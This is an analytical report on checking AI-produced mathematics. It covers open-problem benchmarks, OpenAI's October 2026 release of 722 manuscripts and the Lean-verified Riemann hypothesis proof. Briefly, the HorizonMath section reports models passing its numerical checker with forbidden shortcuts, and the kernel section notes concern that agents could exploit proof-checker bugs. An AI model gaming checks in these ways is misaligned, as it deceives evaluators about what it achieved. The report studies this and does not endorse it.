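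With stronger models, OSVerify reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field, and found in every one a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. This shows that OSVerify can catch subtle errors in advanced work, but not how many false alarms experts would have to read through to find them.

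In an early draft of the Manin constant proof, OSVerify found an error that twelve separate AI reviews had missed, and it suggested corrections for the three places the error affected. OSVerify was running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while the reviewers included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a more capable model is unlikely to explain its success. But this is only one error, and if each ordinary review had a 10% chance of finding it, all twelve would miss it 28% of the time. An OSVerify review also makes many calls to its model, so counting it as one review against twelve exaggerates the contrast.

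Liu describes a similar case in which the checking changed the proof. Q. Tang had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture that two important mathematical bases coincide. Codex reviewed the draft but missed a major error, which OSVerify then found. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again.

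### When author and referee share a blind spot

A referee built from the same model can catch a mistake in a proof because it has not spent hours working on the argument and can focus on one step. This helps with skipped steps, missing assumptions and other errors that the model can recognise when it examines them directly. The Danus team found that telling a model to check its own work in the same session helped only slightly.

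A fresh session does not help if the author and referee rely on the same bad information. In one Danus project on the geometry of singular points, a worker used an incorrect definition of "nilpotent" from a published paper. The verifier, which treats cited sources as correct, accepted the result. Human experts noticed the problem when they read the manuscript, and Danus then withdrew 23 facts, found a reliable source and rebuilt the proof. Repeating the review would probably not have exposed the error, because every new referee would have relied on the same paper.

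A checking loop can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The tangent-class problem required an object with whole-number coefficients, but Danus first constructed one with fractional coefficients. The verifier approved the argument, and the system declared the task finished. Danus solved the original problem only after the human experts pointed out the difference.

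## Tests on unsolved problems under fixed budgets

Liu and his collaborators chose which of their cases to report, and most results that AI companies announce have the same weakness. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that costs, human help and overlap with earlier literature often go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom call an announced solution a numerator without a denominator. A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried 12 or 12,000. They add that developers rarely give different models the same problems, so nobody can tell which model is better or when models first became good enough to solve them.

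A benchmark of open problems can fix most of this. The organisers choose the problems before any model tries them, give every model the same budget, keep people out of the runs, and publish all the results. Using open problems also keeps models from copying finished solutions, but lists of open problems contain mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including a frozen set of 100 open ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of the 100 in early runs on modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, three of them after finding the answer already in the literature.

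### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had argued that the full list made a poor benchmark because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and their solutions used slight variations on well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős he picked 68 conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult of those still open, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

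Each model starts as one agent working from one prompt, with no human help. It can run code, use Lean and a computer algebra system, start subagents, and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and succeeds only if Comparator accepts a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. In the first results, from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. Those problems require a final answer, not a Lean proof, so the gap isn't due only to whether the problems had already been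 solved.

One of the two successes was problem 126, which concerns a set of n whole numbers and the primes that divide at least one sum of two different members. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} gives the sums 3, 4 and 5, and so the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Turán proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. GPT-6 Astra took 16 hours and $247 to prove that it must. Over several runs, the model found three different proofs, the best of which shows that the number of primes is at least a constant times √n.

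The other success, problem 74, concerns infinite graphs in which two colours are enough for any n points once a few edges are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with n. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

GPT-6 Astra ran on a larger budget than the rules allowed. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a third success, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405.

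They also gave the same model further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings, and spent over $220,000 on it in all. The model solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

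Another 56 conjectures had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and every attempt failed. At about three attempts per conjecture, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail on a given conjecture about half the time. But if it had that chance on even ten of the 56, the probability of failing on all ten would be only about 1 in 800. So most of these conjectures were probably well beyond the model at these budgets. The success rates are as uneven as the theory of repeated sampling suggested they might be, with two problems solved on every attempt and most never solved.

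A proof that is expensive to find can still be short. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about trees, which are connected graphs without closed loops. It states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided k is at most n. GPT-6 Astra's proof starts by listing the graph's points in every possible order and marking, in each list, every point joined to the first by an edge. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! lists, and each edge has two ends, so a graph with m edges gives 2m × (n − 1)! marks. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with k points is missing, there are at most (k − 2) × n! marks. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! then gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. The model found this proof in only one of three attempts, and its cost of $363 would have exceeded the benchmark's limit.

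OpenAI's October release accounts for many of the 17 problems solved by 29 October. The release did not follow the benchmark's protocol, so its results do not show what any model would score with $300 per problem.

### OEIS Open and the value of a better harness

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses easier problems, which allows finer comparisons. It uses the same 492 conjectures about integer sequences of which AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44. Most have probably received little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists no references or links for the sequence.

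One of the conjectures, from 2025, states that the remainders of 1², 2², …, n² on division by n add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, and the limit is 24. A model proved the conjecture for $86 by comparing this sum with the sum of the remainders of −1², −2², …, −n², which is 28 when n = 7. The two sums together never exceed n(n − 1), and the first is never larger than the second, so the first is at most n(n − 1)/2, which is within the conjectured limit. Proving that the first sum is never the larger required fairly advanced number theory.

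The basic agent has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining budget, on a computer with Lean and algebra software installed. With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the 492 conjectures, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. With $200 per conjecture on a random subset of 100, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%.

Adamczewski then tested two changes to the basic agent on that subset. One gave it access to the archive of 476,000 papers, and the other added subagents, a persistent memory, a to-do list and a longer prompt. Neither affected accuracy, but with 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small benefit. The archive may also matter more on other problems. Elementary conjectures that few people have studied have little literature to search, whereas Rethlas's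 counterexample in ring theory depended on a technical theorem that its search engine had found.

Choosing a better model or spending more money did raise the scores, with each tenfold increase in spending adding roughly ten percentage points. The basic agent with Claude Opus 4.8 also resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per solution. This comparison doesn't prove that the simple design is better, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus. But it agrees with the earlier finding that a basic loop could prove all nine Erdős statements that the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had proved. On problems like these, a combined system seems to need a strong model and enough money, and to gain little from elaborate organisation. The tests don't show whether it also needs Lean, because every agent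 had it.

### Problems with checkable answers

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems whose answers a program can check without Lean. Ten of the problems have known solutions and are used for calibration. In most of the 113, the model must find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only compute as a decimal. The program compares the model's formula with the number to as many as 20 digits. The prompt gives at most five significant figures of the number, which makes it harder for the model to adjust a formula until it fits.

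One of the numbers, about 1.77425, comes from a 2024 paper that expressed it only as an integral. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation. Other accepted formulas may have only the numerical match behind them.

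GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, has the best score, 11.5%. It solved 13 problems, of which seven were calibration problems and six were open problems, about 6% of the 103 open problems in the benchmark. Each model submitted one answer per problem and the benchmark's verifier only graded it, so the six results did not depend on the verifier's feedback. However, a model that can run code can test a formula itself before submitting it.

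Models can also exploit this kind of checker. A language model screens the answers for forbidden methods, such as solving an equation numerically or writing in the decimal as a constant. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, passed the numerical test on 60 problems, but 50 of those answers failed the screen, leaving ten legitimate solutions.

FrontierMath Open Problems also has a checking program for each of its 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models get four attempts at each problem, with code and web search tools and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. A mathematician has to confirm a solution before it counts towards the published total. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect solver could not score 100%.

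The first unsolved FrontierMath problem that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI congratulated Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had also used ChatGPT on Erdős problems. In September 2026 Epoch AI changed its rules for recording problems that people and AI solve together. Solutions from outside again leave the success rate unknown, because nobody knows how many other people tried the same problems and failed. OpenAI is the only organisation to have bought access to the checking programs, so it can presumably test candidate answers more freely than its competitors.

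### First Proof

First Proof uses mathematicians as its verifiers. Each round has ten unpublished problems from the contributors' own research. The contributors had already solved them with short proofs, so a failure cannot be due to an impossible problem.

Developers tried the first round's problems themselves early in 2026. OpenAI changed its mind about one of its own proofs, which showed the weakness of having developers run their own tests. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, using models available to the public on 28 May. Referees graded the proofs without knowing who or what had written them, and considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. They could ask for minor revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, and the proof still counted as a pass.

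Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven. Pooling the results of all four systems therefore added at most one problem to the best system's total. This gives little support to the idea that different systems make up for one another's failures, though a test of only ten problems is weak evidence.

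### When a strict verifier hides a discovery

A model can find a correct argument and still fail a Lean benchmark because it cannot formalize the argument within the budget. An OpenAI model's proof about the unit distance problem, another Erdős problem, was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that this was mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof cites. An agent with $300 would probably have run out of money and scored zero. The Lean benchmarks also give no credit for partial results, such as a proof that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, even though mathematicians might well consider such a proof the final result on that conjecture.

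Nobody knows how many discoveries FrontierMath Erdős missed in this way. The proofs for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and the one for problem 548 is very short. This would be expected if the need to formalize had filtered out longer arguments, but short, elementary proofs may also be easier to find. First Proof's higher pass rate doesn't settle the question either, because its problems were chosen to have short proofs. Mathematicians could roughly estimate the number by reading the arguments that models had reached when the budget ran out.

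Almost all of these tests compare models within one harness and have no condition without a verifier. *Formal Conjectures* has the closest comparison, in which three models attempted a second set of 100 statements with and without a verifier. Half of these statements are research results that mathematicians have already proved, and the rest are mostly simple checks on definitions.

| Model | One answer, without Lean | Several turns, with Lean |
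|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |

Access to Lean made more difference than the choice of model, as the weakest model with Lean easily beat the strongest without it. But the budgets were very different, since the runs with Lean could take many turns and cost up to $100 per problem. Both groups also had to submit their proofs in Lean, so the models without access to it had to write code they could not test. Even a correct mathematical argument would have failed if the model got the name of a library theorem wrong.

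## Public records of AI results: the October 2026 OpenAI release and the Erdős problem register

A large release of finished results is more useful than the Lean benchmarks as evidence of how a model does without a proof checker. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says almost all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing on one problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

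Most of the results in the release are general theorems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Even if a program could check every counterexample, searches like FunSearch's could have produced only about a fifth of the results.

### How many problems the model solved

OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 9.3%. Publishing the number of attempts was an improvement on the August release of ten results, when Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

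The 372 include partial results, however. OpenAI describes 63% of them as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, by Leech and colleagues' account, which leaves about 10% for other kinds of progress. The success rate therefore depends on what counts:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
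| A full solution with a Lean proof | about 98 | 2.5% |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes 42% of the full solutions had Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of 300 formalized "top-line results" out of 719 manuscripts, which is 42%. If each of the 300 were the main result of a different family, Lean would have confirmed 81% of the families, and the last row would be nearly twice as high. Liu wrote in November that about half the release was unverified when it came out, which fits 42% better than 81%. OpenAI promised to add Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the share should rise.

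The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if the model tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. Important problems may have more literature to build on, or OpenAI may have worked harder on them. Leech and colleagues also recall a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the two figures don't establish a trend because the relative difficulty of the two sets of problems is unknown.

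The cost is uncertain for a similar reason. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That average leaves out the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model produced nothing worth publishing. If each also took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking per published result, at a cost of $1,100 to $11,000. The true cost may be higher, because failed runs can last longer than successful ones. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts cost at least twice as much as most of its successes.

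### Withdrawals and revisions

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By Liu's count, OpenAI had revised fourteen others within days.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have read them all in a day. OSVerify later found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts it reviewed, though none were fatal.

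The sign error also shows how one mistake can invalidate several papers. A 62-page manuscript addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described on 10 October as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

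A Lean proof would rule out a sign error, but the formal statement it proves could still differ from the original problem. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### How alone the model was

According to OpenAI, a single agent worked from one prompt. This rules out a swarm of agents and a person steering the model during the run, but it does not rule out tools. OpenAI did not mention in its announcement whether the agent could run code, search the literature or call Lean, so the result did not necessarily come from the model alone.

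OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues report that only those ten come with their prompts. A prompt can contain a strategy or a useful lemma, and outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished prompts did. The phrase "a single prompt" also doesn't specify how many times OpenAI ran the model on that prompt. The figure of 4,000 is the number of problems, so a problem that took 20 runs would still count once.

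The most famous result in the release is an exception to the single-agent claim. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of the relevant zeros has a real part below 1/8 either, so the paper rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs had ruled them out only in thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow as the imaginary part grows.

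The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the estimate is off by at most about 10^70.

OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computing. If OpenAI included the proof in its average of three hours over 372 results, it took at most about 1,100 hours, the total for all the results.

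People have checked this result unusually well. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended claim. Human experts have also worked through the argument, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But the result and headlines about the release that lead with it are poor evidence of what one agent can do from one prompt. It is also unclear how many other results did not come from a single agent and prompt. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) says "most" of them did, while Slashdot says "almost all".

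OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders cannot settle these questions by running it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but rejected this request, arguing that such tests help it build better tools for science.

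Jiang and colleagues distinguish three ways to reproduce an AI result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the argument independently. For the October results, outsiders can rebuild the Lean proofs, where they exist, and reconstruct the arguments. Only OpenAI can rerun the process, so only it can compare the same model with and without a verifier.

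### The register of Erdős problems

Terence Tao started a public web page that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The page shows more than OpenAI's totals do about how people and models divided the work, because it lists problems that AI solved alone separately from those that people and AI solved together. It also has separate categories for formalizations and literature searches.

Language models first helped with the Erdős problems by searching the literature. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem that the Erdős website listed as open, and it pointed him to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Scientific American later reported that, according to Tao's page, AI had helped move about 100 problems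 into the "solved" column since that October, mostly through literature search.

In many other cases, models had combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with mathematicians. In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human input, according to the article passage that Human Progress quotes. So models still rarely worked alone, perhaps in one case in fifty. The problems they solved alone tended to have short proofs by standard methods, and researchers often found a very similar result in the literature afterwards. Liu gives problem 728 as an example of a minor problem that really was open, though known methods were enough to solve it.

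The two problems are out of about 100 whose status changed, not out of those that a model attempted, so the fraction is not a success rate. People who try ChatGPT at home usually leave no record of their failures.

Adding up the categories would not help either, because one problem can belong to several. For example, Harmonic's Aristotle translated GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs from January 2026 into Lean, so each is both an AI proof and an AI formalization. A problem can also change category when somebody finds an older solution, as happened with number 397 and its olympiad question. An obscure question also counts as much as one that experts had worked on for decades.

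The register is more useful for showing what kind of help AI gave. In its first months, people were usually involved: they asked for a reference, judged a partial argument or suggested what to try next. OpenAI's October results came from a much stronger model, mostly without that human help. They also included several of the hard problems Bloom had picked for FrontierMath Erdős, so the newer successes are not all obscure questions with standard answers.

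### Where the checking happens

One explanation for these results is that the verifier now checks a proof only after the model has found it. OpenAI's August release fits this explanation, since the Lean proofs came last. The October release also supports it. More than half the manuscripts had no Lean proof when OpenAI published them, so OpenAI cannot have selected only manuscripts that passed Lean. The agent may still have used Lean on individual steps, but this model did not need a complete formal check to make discoveries.

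The other explanation is that the model has learned in training to do the checking itself. An early sign came in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American reports that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI's researchers credited longer thinking and general-purpose reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers during practice. One of them says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* that the earlier model o1 thought for seconds, while this one thought for hours.

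By the time of First Proof in early 2026, according to OpenAI researcher James Lee, the company was training a new model with a focus on rigour, so that it could think for many hours and still be confident of its conclusions. The model solved two of the ten First Proof problems when Lee first tried it, and by OpenAI's own estimate it solved at least three more as training continued. OpenAI later changed its mind about one of the proofs. The researchers also sometimes suggested strategies to retry, so the run did not quite test the model alone.

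Both explanations can be true. Leaving the outside check until the end works only if the model rarely builds three hours of work on a false lemma, and training may make such mistakes rare. If so, a verifier contributed to the discoveries before the run began, because reinforcement learning needs something to grade the answers. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details of its training, so the grader could have been a proof checker, another model, people, or some mixture.

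OSVerify found mistakes that the model's own checking had missed, but they did not invalidate the main conclusions. This suggests that the model checks its work well enough to reach true theorems but not well enough to write proofs without errors.

The problems the model failed to solve would be better evidence than the ones it solved. If 95% of the 372 published results are right, about 353 are right and 19 are wrong. The model then had no correct result on about 3,650 problems, and only 19 of those failures, about one in 190, were published. Something filtered out the rest. If every failed run had ended in a finished but wrong proof, the language-model judge in *Checking the Checkers* that accepted a third of wrong answers would have let through more than 1,200.

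The filter could have been the model itself, if it usually reported finding no proof. It could also have been a second model or a team of mathematicians that discarded thousands of wrong proofs before the release. OpenAI could show which it was by publishing how each failed run ended.

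## Case report: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's model produced the October results mostly on its own. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks later, came from a mathematician working with a model, and a proof checker then checked every step. The case therefore has all the parts of a combined system, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### What the hypothesis claims

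For any number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. Some of its zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the others have real part 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate of 78,628 is off by 130. The hypothesis guarantees an error of no more than about 550. For primes below 10^80, the guaranteed limit is about 10^41, compared with roughly 10^70 from the weaker theorem that OpenAI proved in October. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, adds that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis, and these results no longer need that assumption.

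The new proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ..., just as the zeta function is used to study primes as a whole. It does not cover the wider families of functions that people often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

### How the argument works

The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for counting the solutions of an equation modulo a prime. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero at every solution, repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most d/m solutions. A larger m gives a better bound. But a repeated zero is one where the polynomial's derivatives also vanish, and whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians had no obvious way to apply the method to the ordinary primes.

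Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeated zero with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Baiying Liu, 2026) gives a later, shorter version of the argument that shows what the chain does. Let R measure how far a weighted count of the primes up to x exceeds its expected value. Liu bounds the size of one determinant from above and below, and the upper bound contains R multiplied by m, the length of the chain. The two bounds are compatible only if m × R is at most some error term E, so R is at most E/m, the same form as Stepanov's d/m. The chain has about √x links and E grows very slowly, so in suitable units R is at most roughly 1/√x.

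An illustrated guide to the Lean files, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), calls this bound the one hard estimate. The remaining steps use well-understood analysis. A zero with real part above 1/2 would make R exceed the bound at some large x, so there is no such zero, and by symmetry there is none with real part between 0 and 1/2.

### Who did what

Almost everything known about the search comes from the four-page note that Alpöge released with the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then steered the work towards the matching situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

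Mowshowitz's example is the length of the chain. Work on the simplified setting had led Alpöge and Claude to try chaining theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have about √x links. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also credits Claude with the idea of the chain, going further than the passage Mowshowitz quotes. The length mattered because R is at most E/m and a much shorter chain would have given a much weaker theorem.

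Alpöge also says he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the field that supplies the theta lifts. He probably could not have written that part himself in the time. The proof draws on many other fields too, and Quanta Magazine quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

The timeline in the note covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz says the first entry is a determinant argument that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so the work started partly from a rival company's results. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge admits that he is paraphrasing Claude's summary for the parts he knows least, so the account of what Claude did rests partly on Claude's own description.

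Lean's contribution to the search is less clear. Alpöge told Quanta Magazine that he had the result on 16 November, four days before the release. If he and Claude had started the formalization only then, they would have had to write more than four million lines a day. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, averaged about 1.2 million. Unless they used far more computing power, Claude was probably writing Lean before the argument was finished, so the checker could have exposed false steps along the way. Finding out whether it did would require the logs of the work.

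The Riemann proof took far more than a single prompt. An expert chose the analogy to pursue and could change course over six weeks. OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours each, and the model had to choose its own direction. Any comparison of the two would also have to account for the difference in effort, but the total computing time behind the Riemann proof is unknown.

### The release

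On 20 November Alpöge posted the note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, by the count in Fukui (2026), *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. The archive has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and, according to Maier, no comments. There was no paper because Alpöge, by his own account, had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous, unreadable text.

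Quanta Magazine and others reported that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days after the release, Alpöge said that this figure was a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose because he could not make it readable. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take 20 months to read at 100 pages a day.

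### A day of checking

To trust the result, somebody has to read the statement that was proved, but not all 17 million lines. Alpöge and Claude proved the version that was already in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the Lean code. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Experts had written and reviewed this definition before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the problem easier.

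Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had finished most of the checks by the evening of the release:

| Check | Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | About 18:17 | All accepted |
| Run nanoda, a separately written kernel, on the whole proof | 19:05 | Accepted |
| Run con-leche, another separate kernel, on the whole proof | 21:19 | Accepted |
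| Compare the five main theorems with the intended statements | 21:19 | All match |
| Run lean4lean, a further kernel, file by file | About 21:55 | All accepted |

Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but passed once Sutherland raised it. He also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume its conclusion through an added axiom.

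The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) formally certified the theorem and its proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. It goes through four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's exactly. The kernels ran on the exported file, which contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere with them. No journal or referee took part in the certification.

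The communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the exported proof, but Maier writes that the kernel's run on the full export had not yet produced a result on the morning of 22 November. Another volunteer's run may have finished first. The discrepancy matters little, because the kernel had already accepted every file separately and later accepted a full export of a shorter proof.

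A bug that several kernels share could in principle let a false proof through. To guard against this, the communities use con-leche and a related checker, con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. Breitner had only just created con-leche (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026 AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a hard proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

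Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company behind the proof. But a kernel gives the same result no matter who runs it, and both men published material that lets others repeat the work.

At least one manuscript, by J. L. Nielsen, called the proof invalid because some conditions inside it are always true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers this objection. A condition that is always true cannot make the conclusion false. If a lemma proves only something trivial, a later step that needs more from it will fail the kernel's check. A trivial definition in the theorem's statement would be a serious problem, but the definition there comes from Mathlib.

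Volunteers also tested whether the formal statement has the intended meaning by deriving a simpler result from it. According to Maier, they combined the proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but does not involve the zeta function, so a reader needs much less mathematics to check the formal statement.

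### Shortening and explaining the proof

Alpöge had predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, perhaps immediately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. On 26 November, the compact edition passed a full five-hour run of Comparator with six kernels.

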